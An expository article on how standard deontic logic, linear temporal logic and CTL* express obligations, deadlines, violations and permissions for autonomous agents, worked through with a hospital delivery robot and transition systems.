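# What deontic logic, linear temporal logic and CTL* can say about duties and permissions, and what reasoning in them costs

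## Three logics and the questions asked of them

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Temporal logic deals with statements whose truth changes over time, such as "the door is open". Researchers who build autonomous agents use both because they want those agents to respect norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, possibly under a condition. Norms can be legal, social or ethical. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the examples of traffic law for self-driving cars, queuing in public places and fairness in automated decisions. Duties and permissions are regulative norms, which direct behaviour. Deontic logicians also recognise constitutive norms, which fix what counts as what, such as the rule that paper bearing certain European Union symbols counts as money (an example from King's 2016 thesis, *Governing Governance*).

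A norm in plain English is usually enough for a human colleague, who fills its gaps from experience. A program has no such experience. It has to work out which norms apply to its situation before it acts, and, as *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out, it may be unable to comply with all of them. A formal language gives each norm an exact meaning, so that a computer can do this reasoning and an engineer can check it. King adds that the law benefits too, because people who apply the same formal reasoning to the same rules reach predictable verdicts.

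King also distinguishes hard constraints, which nobody can break, from soft ones, which an agent can break and sometimes will. A wall across a corridor is a hard constraint, and a "no entry" sign is a soft one. Norms for agents are mostly soft, so a language for them needs a way to describe cases where an agent breaks them.

A small example will do for all three logics. A robot carries things around a hospital under these norms:

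- Duty: once a nurse has loaded a blood sample, the robot must take it to the laboratory.
- Prohibition: the robot must not enter the isolation ward.
- Permission: when a nurse calls from the isolation ward, the robot may enter it.

Four atomic statements describe the facts: *sample* (the robot is carrying a sample), *lab* (it is handing one over in the laboratory), *ward* (it is in the isolation ward) and *call* (a nurse is calling it to the ward). The permission is in tension with the prohibition.

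### Standard deontic logic

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), standard deontic logic (SDL) is the most cited and most studied system in the field. It adds one operator, O, for "it is obligatory that", to propositional logic. Permission, Pp, is defined as ¬O¬p, so p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory. Prohibition is O¬p. Many deontic logicians write F for prohibition, but temporal logicians use that letter for "eventually".

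Two axioms and two rules do the work, on top of the truths of propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p
- From p and p → q, infer q.
- If p is a theorem, so is Op.

Given the definition of P, the second axiom is equivalent to Op → Pp, meaning that whatever is obligatory is permissible. It rules out conflicting duties, since Op and O¬p can never both hold. The last rule makes every logical truth obligatory, so the robot has a "duty" to be in the ward or not in the ward. Logicians accept this rule because it makes SDL a normal modal logic, a family whose mathematics they already understand, though few defend it as ethics.

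The meaning of O comes from possible worlds. A model has a set of worlds, and for each world w it picks out the worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of w, where every obligation in force at w holds good. Each world must have at least one ideal world. Then:

- Op is true at w when p is true in every world that is ideal for w.
- Pp is true at w when p is true in at least one of them.

Suppose there are two ideal worlds. The robot delivers its sample and stays out of the ward in both, but plays a chime in only one. Then delivering is obligatory, entering the ward is forbidden, and the chime is optional. Every statement falls into exactly one of those classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke-Style Semantics for SDL* states that the formulas provable from SDL's axioms are exactly those true at every world of every such model.

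To prove Op → Pp, suppose Op is true at w. Then p is true in all the ideal worlds for w. There is at least one such world, so p is true in at least one, which is what Pp means. The proof fails without the requirement that some ideal world exists, because if w had none, Op would be true and Pp false for every p.

Op → p, by contrast, is not valid. Suppose that in the actual world the robot carries a sample and leaves it in a cupboard, but in all the worlds ideal for the actual world, it delivers the sample. Then O *lab* is true at the actual world and *lab* is false there. This is possible because the definition does not require a world to be among its own ideal worlds. Obligation therefore differs from necessity, for which "if it is necessary, it is true" does hold, and SDL allows obligations to be violated, as soft constraints require. Some logicians add the axiom O(Op → p), which means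 that it ought to be the case that obligations are fulfilled, but even this is not provable in SDL alone.

In SDL the robot's duty becomes

sample → O lab

The obvious alternative is O(sample → lab), but only sample → O lab yields a present duty to deliver from the fact that the robot is carrying a sample. Neither formula represents time. The nurse loads the sample before the robot reaches the laboratory, but SDL evaluates a formula at a world, not at a moment, and cannot express the order of events. Broersen et al. note that most deontic formalisms have no temporal operators. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), a study of the legal-norms language eFLINT, makes a similar criticism of languages built directly on modal logic and says they also lack actions and events.

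### Linear temporal logic

Temporal logic starts from a model of how a system can move. A transition system is a set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which, along with a label on each state for the atomic statements true there. A run is one infinite path through it. Here is a transition system for the robot, which starts in Dock:

| State | True there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
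| Dock | none of the four | Dock, Loaded, Called |
| Loaded | sample | Loaded, Laboratory |
| Laboratory | lab | Dock |
| Called | call | Dock, Ward |
| Ward | ward | Dock |

The robot can idle in Dock indefinitely. It can also idle in Loaded, which is a flaw in its program.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has formulas that are true or false of a single infinite sequence of states, such as a run. On top of propositional logic it has four operators:

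- Xp: p is true at the next state.
- Fp: p is true now or at some later state (eventually).
- Gp: p is true now and at every later state (always).
- p U q: q is true now or at some later state, and p is true at every state before that (until).

The letters p and q can stand for whole formulas, because each operator changes the point in the run from which they are evaluated. Xp is true of a run when p is true of the run without its first state. F and G can each be defined from the other, since "always p" means "not eventually not p". Fp is the special case of U in which the left-hand side is trivially true.

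Engineers use LTL to write requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives the example of a messaging system in which every message must eventually get an acknowledgement and must not carry the mark "sent" before then: G(sent → (¬marked U acknowledged)). The robot's duty has a similar shape:

G(sample → F lab)

This is true of the run Dock, Loaded, Laboratory, Dock, Dock and so on forever, but false of the run that reaches Loaded and stays there.

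A transition system usually has many runs. By convention, it satisfies a formula when all its runs do, as set out for instance in lecture slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW). A system can therefore fail both a formula and its negation, although a single run cannot. The robot, for example, does not satisfy G¬ward, because one of its runs goes through the ward. It does not satisfy the negation, F ward, either, because on another run it never leaves Dock.

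The LTL version of the duty expresses the time order that SDL lacked, but it sets no deadline, so a run on which the robot delivers the sample after a year still satisfies it. It also doesn't express the obligation. G(sample → F lab) would be equally true of a robot that is under no duty but runs on rails that lead only to the laboratory. When the robot fails to deliver, the formula is false, whereas in SDL the duty stays true while the robot breaks it.

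The permission is harder to express. A robot that is permitted to enter the ward when a nurse calls acts within its permission whether it enters or stays outside, so we can't tell from any single run whether it had the option.

### CTL*

CTL* adds two path quantifiers to LTL. Aφ is true at a state when φ is true of every run that starts there, and Eφ when φ is true of at least one. The name "computation tree logic" comes from the way the possible runs from a state branch like a tree. A formula is true or false relative to a state and a run through that state. X, U, F and G are evaluated along that run, while A and E range over all the runs the system could take from that state.

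CTL* allows quantifiers and temporal operators to be mixed freely. Computation tree logic (CTL) is the restricted form in which A or E must stand immediately before every temporal operator, so AG and EF are allowed but EGFp is not. LTL also fits inside CTL*, because the "all runs" convention is equivalent to putting A in front of an LTL formula and checking it at the starting state.

In the robot's Loaded state, EF lab is true and AF lab is false. It can deliver the sample, but it might not. Now take the stronger formula

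AG(sample → EF lab)

which is true of a system when delivery is always still possible for a robot that has a sample. No LTL formula is equivalent to it, and a short argument shows why. Deleting an arrow from a transition system can only remove runs. If all the runs satisfied an LTL formula before, the remaining ones still do, so a deletion never turns a satisfied LTL formula into an unsatisfied one. But delete the arrow from Loaded to Laboratory and AG(sample → EF lab) goes from true to false.

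With E available, the permission at last has something to correspond to:

AG(call → EX ward)

The formula means that whenever a nurse calls, at least one of the robot's possible next states is in the ward. This is true of the robot in the table, but the formula doesn't distinguish what the robot *can* do from what it *may* do. If the hospital banned the robot from the ward without exception but nobody changed the software, the transition from Called to Ward would remain and the formula would still be true. A and E range over the paths the system can take, and a transition system doesn't mark which paths are acceptable unless someone adds that information.

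### Are the norms consistent, does the robot comply, what should it do?

A designer with a set of norms and a robot will have at least three questions, and each corresponds to a standard problem in logic.

A set of norms is consistent if it is satisfiable, meaning that all its formulas can be true together. In SDL the hospital's norms are sample → O lab, O¬ward and call → P ward. This set is satisfiable, since all three can be true in a world where no nurse calls. Adding the fact *call* makes it unsatisfiable, because the permission then yields P ward, which is short for ¬O¬ward and contradicts the prohibition. A check on the norms alone therefore passes them, and the conflict appears only when the designer adds a situation in which both the permission and the prohibition apply. A human reader would probably take the permission as an exception to the prohibition, but SDL has no concept of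 an exception.

Temporal norms can conflict with the building's layout as well as with each other. Suppose that the only way to the laboratory leads through the isolation ward, so that F lab → (¬lab U ward) is true of every run. Suppose also that the robot has the duty G(sample → F lab) and is under the prohibition G¬ward, and that somebody eventually loads a sample (F sample). The duty then requires the robot to reach the laboratory eventually. To get there it has to pass through the ward, which the prohibition forbids. Although each of the four formulas looks harmless, they are unsatisfiable together.

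To ask whether a particular robot complies, the designer first needs a formula for compliance. A compliance formula is a temporal formula true of exactly the runs that break no norm in a given set. For the norm "p is obligatory when q", the usual candidate is

G(q → p)

that is, at every moment at which q is true, p is true too. With *sample* for q and F lab for p this is the robot's duty, and its whole compliance formula, if the prohibition admits no exceptions, is G(sample → F lab) ∧ G¬ward. The permission contributes no part of its own, because no run can break a permission. Researchers disagree about whether such a formula represents the norm or only the behaviour the norm asks for.

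Model checking is the question of whether a given system satisfies a given formula. The robot in the table violates both its duty and its prohibition, and the run that stays in Loaded forever is a counterexample an engineer can use. Removing the arrow from Loaded to itself makes the robot fulfil the duty, and removing the arrow from Called to Ward makes it obey the prohibition. The repaired robot complies, but it also never goes into the ward when a nurse calls. The check doesn't detect this because the compliance formula doesn't cover permissions.

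The verdict is also all or nothing, so a robot that loses one sample in ten thousand fails just as one that loses them all does. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises a related objection to deontic approaches, which output only "permitted", "forbidden" or "obligatory". It proposes deriving from each norm a numerical degree of compliance that a controller can use continuously.

Synthesis addresses what the robot *should* do by constructing a behaviour that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. The designer must decide who controls what. If the nurses decide when to load a sample and when to call, and the robot decides where to go, then the strategy "from Loaded go to Laboratory, from Called go back to Dock" satisfies the compliance formula no matter how the nurses act. If the robot could also refuse samples, it could satisfy the formula more easily by never accepting one.

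Synthesis is much more demanding than satisfiability because it requires a strategy that fulfils the duty whatever others do, not just one run on which the duty is fulfilled. If a porter has a key to the laboratory door, the delivery duty is still satisfiable, because the porter leaves the door open on some runs, but no strategy guarantees delivery against a porter who keeps it locked. Roboticists have worked on this problem for some time. The bibliography of *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) includes several methods for synthesising the motion of one or many robots from temporal-logic specifications, and others for finding a least-violating plan when the specification is infeasible. The difficulty of answering a question depends on both the question and the logic; model checking, for example, is harder for CTL* than for CTL.

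### How the logics came to be used for norms

Medieval philosophers, in the Islamic world and later in Europe, noticed that obligation and permission behave somewhat like necessity and possibility. Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926, but in his system "it ought to be that p" was equivalent to p, so philosophers gave it up. Modern deontic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, and SDL is a tidied version of his system. Temporal logic began separately with Arthur Prior, who from the 1950s developed a logic of tense to think about free will and the open future. Saul Kripke suggested the branching picture of time to him in a 1958 letter. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 with LTL, as a language for describing what programs do while they run. In the 1980s, E. Allen Emerson developed CTL with Edmund Clarke and CTL* with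 Joseph Halpern.

None of that temporal work was about norms. Researchers have since combined the two lines, mostly through hybrid logics. Normative Temporal Logic, as the eFLINT study describes it, replaces CTL's path quantifiers with operators for obligation and permission. Temporal Defeasible Logic combines time with rules that admit exceptions. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds obligation and time to STIT logic, a logic of agency built on "the agent sees to it that", and cites earlier logics for deadlines and for obligations that carry over from one moment to the next. Others use deontic temporal logics to verify ethical properties of AI systems. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), which combines norms with the agent's beliefs about which of them apply, still describes deontic logics as the principal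 tool for reasoning about norms.

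## Obligations that extend over time

The robot's duty to deliver a sample, G(sample → F lab), sets no deadline, so the robot could take a year and still comply. Most real duties are more specific about time. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, classifies duties by what must happen while they are in force. A maintenance obligation requires something to be true at every moment of that period, and an achievement obligation requires it to be true at least once. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, add punctual obligations, which an agent must fulfil as soon as something triggers them.

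### Keeping something true and getting something done

If the robot must keep its medicine drawer locked at all times, the compliance formula is G locked. Maintenance duties usually end at some point, however. Suppose that after a spill the robot must keep its warning light on until a cleaner arrives:

G(spill → (light U cleaner))

The formula light U cleaner is slightly too strong. The operator U requires the cleaner to arrive eventually, so a run in which nobody comes violates the formula even if the light never goes out. The "weak until" operator, written W, removes this requirement, where p W q abbreviates (p U q) ∨ Gp. With light W cleaner, the robot complies by keeping the light on until the cleaner arrives, or forever if nobody comes.

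Some duties last until the agent itself discharges them. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding) gives the example of a borrower who has no agreed date for repaying a loan but must pay interest every year until repaying it. With one state per year, the compliance formula is interest U repaid. The strong until is right here because the borrower has also promised to repay.

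In SDL, the same formula, O light, expresses both a duty to keep the light on and a duty to flash it once. Adding an atomic statement *guard*, meaning "the light stays on until the cleaner comes", and writing O guard doesn't solve this. An atomic statement has no inner structure in SDL, so O guard doesn't imply that the light must be on now or that the duty ends when the cleaner arrives.

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, argues that an achievement duty without a deadline, such as F lab, is hardly a duty at all. A smoker obliged to stop smoking at some time in the future can claim at every moment that he will stop later, and nobody can prove him wrong. Most deontic logicians hold that an obligation must be possible to violate.

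Broersen considers two objections. The first is that somebody who has to return a library book some day can violate that duty by burning the book. The second is that a program's design may fail to meet an open-ended requirement set by its designer, such as dividing its effort fairly among its goals. He accepts both objections but replies that a duty to return a book is a duty to bring it back, not merely to avoid destroying it, and that a smoker cannot destroy the possibility of stopping.

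In LTL, the run on which the robot idles in Loaded forever violates F lab, but no finite part of that run does. A designer who examines the program can therefore find the fault, but a nurse who watches the robot can never say that it has broken its duty.

### Medicine before noon

Suppose a doctor orders a medicine at nine o'clock and the robot must hand it over before noon. With the atomic statements *order*, *medicine* (the robot is handing it over) and *noon*, the compliance formula is

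G(order → (¬noon U medicine))

On the following run, the robot is an hour late:

| Time | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 1:00 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True there | order | none | none | noon | medicine | none |

Evaluated at nine o'clock, ¬noon U medicine requires a later state where *medicine* holds, with *noon* false in every state before it. The robot hands over the medicine only at one o'clock, so the run violates the duty. The weaker formula F medicine, which sets no deadline, is true of the same run. The deadline also makes the violation detectable at a definite moment, because after twelve o'clock nothing the robot does can make the formula true.

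The formula ¬noon U medicine also holds if the handover happens exactly at noon, because U constrains only the states before the handover. To rule that out, the designer can write ¬noon U (medicine ∧ ¬noon). If the deadline is a fixed number of steps away, the designer can repeat X instead. For example, medicine ∨ X medicine ∨ XX medicine means that the handover happens within two steps.

It is less obvious how to treat a duty whose deadline never arrives. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) proposes a logic for duties with deadlines. A companion paper by the same four researchers, *Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues), discusses the choices behind that logic and describes three options for this case. The first is that no such duty can exist, so the logic must require F noon before it recognises a duty. The second is that the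 duty exists but has no force, which in LTL is ¬noon W medicine. The third is that the agent still has to comply at some time, which is ¬noon U medicine.

Whether to use weak or strong "until" depends on the duty. In Broersen's example, Dutch drivers must signal before they turn. A driver who never turns has no need to signal, so this duty takes the weak version, ¬turn W signal. A patient still needs medicine if the ward clock stops, so the hospital would want the strong version, which requires that the medicine eventually be given.

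The compliance formula also doesn't specify who must act. If the robot forgets the medicine and a nurse delivers it at eleven, the formula is still true. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, so a co-author writes it for him. If the duty is personal, the logic has to connect the result with the agent. Dignum and colleagues do this with a "sees to it that" operator of the kind found in STIT logic.

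Some obligations lapse when their deadline passes, while others persist. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which there is no point in submitting after the deadline, with a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the month allowed for payment. The robot's obligation to deliver medicine by noon can be of either kind, since at one o'clock a sedative for a noon operation is useless but an antibiotic is still needed.

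The compliance formula can't distinguish them. Adding F medicine to it doesn't express the surviving duty, because ¬noon U medicine already implies F medicine, so the longer formula is true of exactly the same runs. A designer who checks the two formulas separately can tell a late robot, which satisfies F medicine, from a robot that never delivers, which does not. But neither formula expresses that the late robot is under a duty at one o'clock.

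### How duties carry over

Before the deadline, at least, LTL has a simple account of what remains to be done. The formula ¬noon U medicine is equivalent to

medicine ∨ (¬noon ∧ X(¬noon U medicine))

The requirement to deliver by noon is met if and only if the robot delivers now, or it is not yet noon and the same requirement is met from the next moment on. A program that monitors the robot can use this equivalence to update the requirement at every step. If noon comes without a delivery, the requirement reduces to a contradiction, and the monitor can no longer use it to determine what the robot should do.

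It is harder to get the same behaviour from the operator O. One would like to have

(O F medicine ∧ ¬medicine) → X O F medicine

that is, if the robot has to deliver sooner or later and doesn't do so now, then at the next moment it still has to. The obvious way to combine SDL with LTL is to replace ideal worlds by ideal runs, and to compare each moment of the actual run with the same moment of the ideal ones. Suppose the robot delivers at nine on some ideal runs and at ten or eleven on others. At nine o'clock F medicine is true of all of them, so O F medicine is true. The actual robot waits. At ten o'clock, the ideal runs on which it delivered at nine contain no further delivery, so F medicine is false of them and O F medicine is false too. The robot has got rid of its duty by waiting an hour.

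The solution is to compare the actual run only with ideal runs that have the same past. At ten o'clock this excludes the runs with a nine o'clock delivery. The robot delivers in all the remaining runs, so it again has a duty to deliver. However, the principle that logicians call "no learning", XOp → OXp, no longer holds. It says that if p will be obligatory at the next moment, it is already obligatory now that p be true at that moment. At ten the robot must deliver at ten or later, but at nine it had no such duty, because it could have delivered at once. Soldà and colleagues note that this principle was dropped from an earlier combination of LTL and SDL for this reason.

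The repair works only while at least one ideal run matches what has happened so far. Once the robot misses its noon deadline, no ideal run does. Someone then has to choose which of the remaining runs count as best, and that choice determines whether the duty still holds after the deadline.

Balbiani, Broersen and Brunel encountered the problem of unmet duties in the verification of security policies. In *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations*, they looked for decision procedures for logics in which unmet duties carry over to later times.

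Soldà and colleagues handle this more directly, with a special atomic statement called a "repeater". It creates an obligation in one state and then copies itself into the next until a stopping condition becomes true. In their example, a pandemic rule requires a person who tests positive to stay in quarantine until a negative test. The repeater produces a fresh duty to be in quarantine at each moment, so someone who leaves on Monday still has the duty on Tuesday and can violate it again. By contrast, the LTL formula quarantine U negative is false of such a person's run whether they left once or fifty times.

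For a duty to report the quarantine before the negative test, by contrast, the repeater creates an obligation only when the person reports or the deadline arrives, so the duty yields one fulfilment or one violation. Soldà and colleagues had another reason not to place O in front of a whole temporal formula. Paying by January implies paying by any later date, so a single payment would fulfil any number of duties that nobody had imposed, and a count of fulfilled duties would be meaningless.

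A rule can also cancel a duty by stopping its repeater, for example when the lockdown ends. An LTL formula can allow for this too, as in quarantine U (negative ∨ lifted), but only if its author anticipated the exception.

### Marking violations

An old idea from deontic logic provides the missing formula for "the robot now has a duty" without a new operator. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger each proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity. In Anderson's version, p is obligatory when the failure of p necessarily brings about a violation or a sanction. In Kanger's, p is obligatory when it necessarily follows from everything being as the norms require.

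The two are equivalent if we use a violation marker, V, an atomic statement that is true in a state where some norm is broken. Broersen points out that this marker, Anderson's constant, is part of the language, whereas the ideal worlds of SDL are part of the model and no formula refers to them.

In CTL* the definition of "p is obligatory" becomes

A(G¬V → p)

Here p is a temporal formula, and the whole formula means that p is true on every possible run with no violation from now on. For the medicine, p is ¬noon U medicine. Suppose V is true at noon whenever the robot has an order outstanding. Then, as long as noon always comes, every violation-free run from nine o'clock includes a delivery before noon, so the duty is in force at nine. This holds even if the robot is going to break the duty by delivering at one o'clock, because that run contains V at noon and the definition covers only violation-free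 runs.

The definition also accounts for the laws of SDL. If p → q and p are both true of every violation-free run, so is q. A logical truth is true of every run and therefore obligatory. Op → ¬O¬p holds provided that there is some violation-free run, written EG¬V. Otherwise p and ¬p are both obligatory, because any statement is true of every violation-free run when there are none. EG¬V therefore corresponds to SDL's requirement that every world have an ideal world. A statement is permitted if it is true of at least one violation-free run.

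Translating norms into CTL* is also useful in practice, because existing methods for CTL* then apply to them. Broersen gives a similar reason for translating his formalization of duties into alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a relative of CTL with operators for what a group of agents can bring about. RoCTL*, an extension of CTL*, has an obligation operator defined directly in terms of failure-free paths.

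What the definition leaves open is when the violation occurs. If p is obligatory and the actual run doesn't satisfy it, all that follows is FV: there is a violation now or later. For a deadline one would like V to be true at the deadline. The simpler of the two definitions in *Meeting the Deadline* achieves this. Without its agency operator, and for the medicine, it is

¬E(¬medicine U (noon ∧ ¬V))

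Every possible run that reaches noon has either a delivery beforehand or a violation at noon. But Dignum and colleagues found that the formula makes too many things obligatory, because it turns anything the agent is certain to do into a duty. Suppose the robot's maker has programmed it to play a chime every morning. Then every run that reaches noon has a chime beforehand, so the same formula is true with *chime* in place of *medicine*, which makes the chime a duty.

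They trace the fault to a missing causal link. The formula requires a violation whenever the agent fails to act, but it doesn't require that violations come only from such failures. Their second definition adds this requirement. On every run the deadline must arrive, with no violation before it. If the agent acts in time, no violation may follow. If it doesn't, V must be true from the deadline onwards.

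The stricter definition still gives wrong results. If the robot chimes every morning on every run and never violates anything, the definition makes the chime a duty. It also fails when the robot has two duties but only one violation marker. Suppose the robot delivers the medicine on time but, on some run, later loses a blood sample, which makes V true. The definition allows no violation after a timely delivery, so it implies that the robot had no duty to deliver the medicine.

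Dignum and colleagues see the need for more than one marker. Rent falls due every month, and a tenant who misses March's payment has not thereby missed April's, so they consider giving each obligation its own identifier. But separate identifiers leave the duties logically unconnected. Their example is a researcher who is obliged to pay a conference fee and then, after a budget cut, forbidden to pay for any conference. These norms conflict, but the conflict cannot be derived if their markers are unrelated. If each marker instead includes the content and deadline of its duty, it becomes a modal operator like O, and the reduction is no longer simple.

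Treating violations as permanent also causes problems. It doesn't fit legal systems, which let people make up for a violation by paying a fine. If V stays true forever after a missed deadline, no violation-free run remains, so A(G¬V → p) is true for every p and everything becomes obligatory.

A more basic objection to the whole approach is that it presupposes what it is meant to explain. The marker is true where a norm is broken, so somebody must already know what the norms require before the formula can give an answer. For the medicine, the designer would have to write a rule such as

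G(V ↔ (noon ∧ due))

where *due* is true from the order until the handover. That rule is already a formalisation of the norm, and all the hard decisions go into it. If V is true only at a missed noon, then at one o'clock the robot can do nothing more without further violations, and its duty has lapsed. If the hospital adds a violation at two o'clock for a robot that still hasn't delivered, then at one o'clock every violation-free run includes a delivery by two, and the duty has survived. The reduction gives the right verdict in both cases but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

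If V can never be true, A(G¬V → p) amounts to Ap, and every obligation is a hard constraint. If V is always true, everything is obligatory. Broersen observes that in his logic, too, an impossible penalty turns a norm into a constraint, and that a penalty that always applies leaves the norm without normative meaning.

The reduction is therefore circular as a philosophical definition of obligation, unless we have an independent account of what a violation is. SDL does no better, because it takes the ideal worlds as given. The circularity matters less to an engineer, who has to turn the norms into something a computer can test anyway and can then use V to reason about which duties are in force.

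### Every second step

LTL has a further limit that is not specific to obligations. Suppose the robot must report its position at every second step, starting now, and may report or not at the steps between. Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that no LTL formula is true of exactly the compliant runs.

A natural attempt is

report ∧ G(report → XX report)

This formula requires a report at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. But if the robot reports at step 1, it must also report at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, so reporting at those steps is no longer optional.

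Every attempt fails on some run in which the robot reports at every step except one. Steps start at 0, so if there are k reports before the gap, the gap falls at step k, and the run complies exactly when k is odd. Each X in an LTL formula moves the evaluation forward by one step, so a formula with n occurrences of X can refer to exact steps only up to n steps ahead. U reaches further, but it can express only that something eventually happens and what is true until then, not whether the number of steps was odd or even. When k is greater than n, the formula therefore has the same truth value for a gap at step k and a gap at step k + 1. Exactly one of those runs complies, so the formula is wrong about one of them.

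CTL* has the same limit, because along a single run it has only LTL's operators. Linear dynamic logic does not. It allows regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, to describe stretches of a run. The duty becomes

[(true; true)\*] report

Here "true; true" matches any two steps, the star allows any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "after every sequence of steps that matches". The formula therefore requires a report after every even number of steps, starting at 0, and nothing in between.

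Some duties apply on alternate occasions. A patient may need a drug every other day, and some cities let cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate days. LTL usually doesn't have to count these occasions, because the calendar already distinguishes them. If *odd* is an atomic statement about the date, G(odd → drug) expresses the patient's schedule. The recurring duties that Dignum and colleagues mention can also be expressed with statements about the date. Monthly rent is G(month-start → (¬month-end U rent)), and a salary due between the 25th and the end of the month has the same form.

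The difficult cases are norms where nothing in the world marks the alternation, such as a rule that an inspector must check every second delivery. Even then, the designer can add an atomic statement to the transition system that switches between true and false with each delivery, and write an ordinary LTL formula about it. This does not contradict Wolper's theorem, because the formula depends on a statement that was not in the original language. For most norms, the addition needs one extra bit of memory.

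## Permission in its several senses

The robot's permission to enter the isolation ward when a nurse calls has no compliance formula, because no run can violate it. It is also unclear what a formula for it should express, since "may" has at least three meanings.

Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. The hospital's rule book doesn't mention chimes, so the robot may play one.

A strong permission needs at least one norm that explicitly permits the act, as Governatori and Rotolo (2019) put it in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, whereas a weak one requires only that nothing forbids the act. The permission to enter the ward is strong because somebody at the hospital granted it as an exception to the general ban.

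Free-choice permission leaves the choice between alternatives to the person addressed. A visitor told "you may have tea or coffee" understands that each is allowed. Similarly, if the rule book says that the robot may recharge at the north dock or the south dock, choosing the south dock should not break the rules.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a permission is weak or strong. Suppose one hospital's rules don't mention chimes and another's include the sentence "the robot may play a chime". The same runs comply with both sets of rules. The difference appears only when both hospitals later ban noise at night. At the first hospital, the chime is then forbidden at night, but at the second, somebody has to decide whether the permission still holds despite the ban.

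Input/output logic, which treats each norm as a pair of a condition and a consequence, divides permission more finely, into negative, positive static and dynamic permission. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) extends this scheme to a wide class of non-classical logics. Negative permission is weak permission. Positive static permission covers whatever follows from an explicit permission together with the duties in force. Dynamic permission covers whatever a lawmaker couldn't forbid without contradicting a permission already granted. For example, suppose the norms permit entering the ward when a nurse calls but don't mention entering at night. Entering at night is dynamically permitted, because a ban on it would contradict the existing permission on any night when a nurse calls.

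### Why LTL has no formula for an option

Permission to enter the ward seems to require at least that entering is possible, which CTL* expresses as EF ward. LTL has no equivalent formula, for the same reason that it has none for AG(sample → EF lab). Deleting the arrow from Called to Ward makes EF ward false, but the deletion only removes runs, so the robot still satisfies every LTL formula it satisfied before.

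Reading "permitted" as "eventually true" doesn't help, because a permission would then be false if the robot never used it. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina 2016), which replies to Governatori's case against LTL, remarks that this translation fails "as could be expected".

An engineer with an LTL model checker can still find out whether the ward is reachable by checking the negation, G¬ward. If the check fails, the counterexample is a run that enters the ward, so EF ward is true. This works as well as having a formula when the engineer has a single reachability question.

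The same trick doesn't work for "it always remains possible to deliver a sample", AG EF lab. Add a state called Stuck to the robot's transition system, in which none of the four atomic statements is true. The robot can enter Stuck from Dock and then stays there forever, perhaps because its battery is flat. A run that ends in Stuck makes the same atomic statements true at each step as a run that idles in Dock instead. Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on those statements, so every LTL formula has the same truth value on both systems. But AG EF lab is true of the original system and false of the one with Stuck, so no LTL check can test for it by passing or failing, and neither can any combination of LTL checks.

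Standing permissions have the same problem. Suppose the robot has a second Called state, where the same atomic statements are true but the only arrow leads to Dock. When a nurse calls, the robot can then enter the ward from one Called state but not the other, so AG(call → EX ward) is false, but exactly the same LTL formulas hold as before.

Systems that write norms in LTL therefore tend to leave out permissions. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a vacuum-cleaning robot LTL norms such as keeping all rooms clean and not talking to people who are speaking. They use no deontic operators and treat every norm as implicitly obligatory. To permit the robot to interrupt people in an emergency, the designer would have to write that exception into the norm about talking.

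### A path without violations

EF ward describes what the robot can do, not what it may do. With the violation marker V, CTL* can express the permission too:

E(G¬V ∧ F ward)

At least one possible run enters the ward and contains no violation. This is the negation of the prohibition A(G¬V → G¬ward), just as Pp is the negation of O¬p in SDL, so it expresses weak permission. Suppose that, if the hospital bans the robot from the ward, V is true in the Ward state:

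| Situation | EF ward | E(G¬V ∧ F ward) |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, door open | true | true |
| Ban, door open | true | false |
| No ban, door bricked up | false | false |

In the last row, the formula for prohibition is true even though nobody has forbidden anything, because no run enters the ward. By the same reasoning, a robot on wheels that cannot climb stairs counts as forbidden to climb them. A designer who wants to count only real prohibitions can add the condition EF ward.

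The formula also requires that no violation ever follows. Suppose a robot that has been in the ward must be disinfected by evening, and the disinfection station is closed. Every run through the ward then leads to a violation, so the robot has no permission to enter, although no norm forbids entering. This suits a planner, but a lawyer would more likely say that the entry was lawful and the failure to disinfect was not, which corresponds to the weaker formula E(¬V U (ward ∧ ¬V)).

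*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines prohibition only in terms of the next step. An act is forbidden to an agent under a particular norm if performing it leads to a violation in all next steps. An act that leads to a violation in only some of them is not forbidden.

All these definitions make an act permissible when there is *some* way to do it without a violation. A much stricter definition requires *every* way of doing it to be free of violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic of actions in which an action is "strongly permissible" if it always ends in an acceptable state. (This use of "strong" is unrelated to explicit norms.) In CTL* the corresponding condition for entering the ward at the next step is A(X ward → X¬V). If the robot can enter with or without a protective cover, and entering without one is a violation, then entering is permissible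 in the "some way" sense but not in the "every way" sense.

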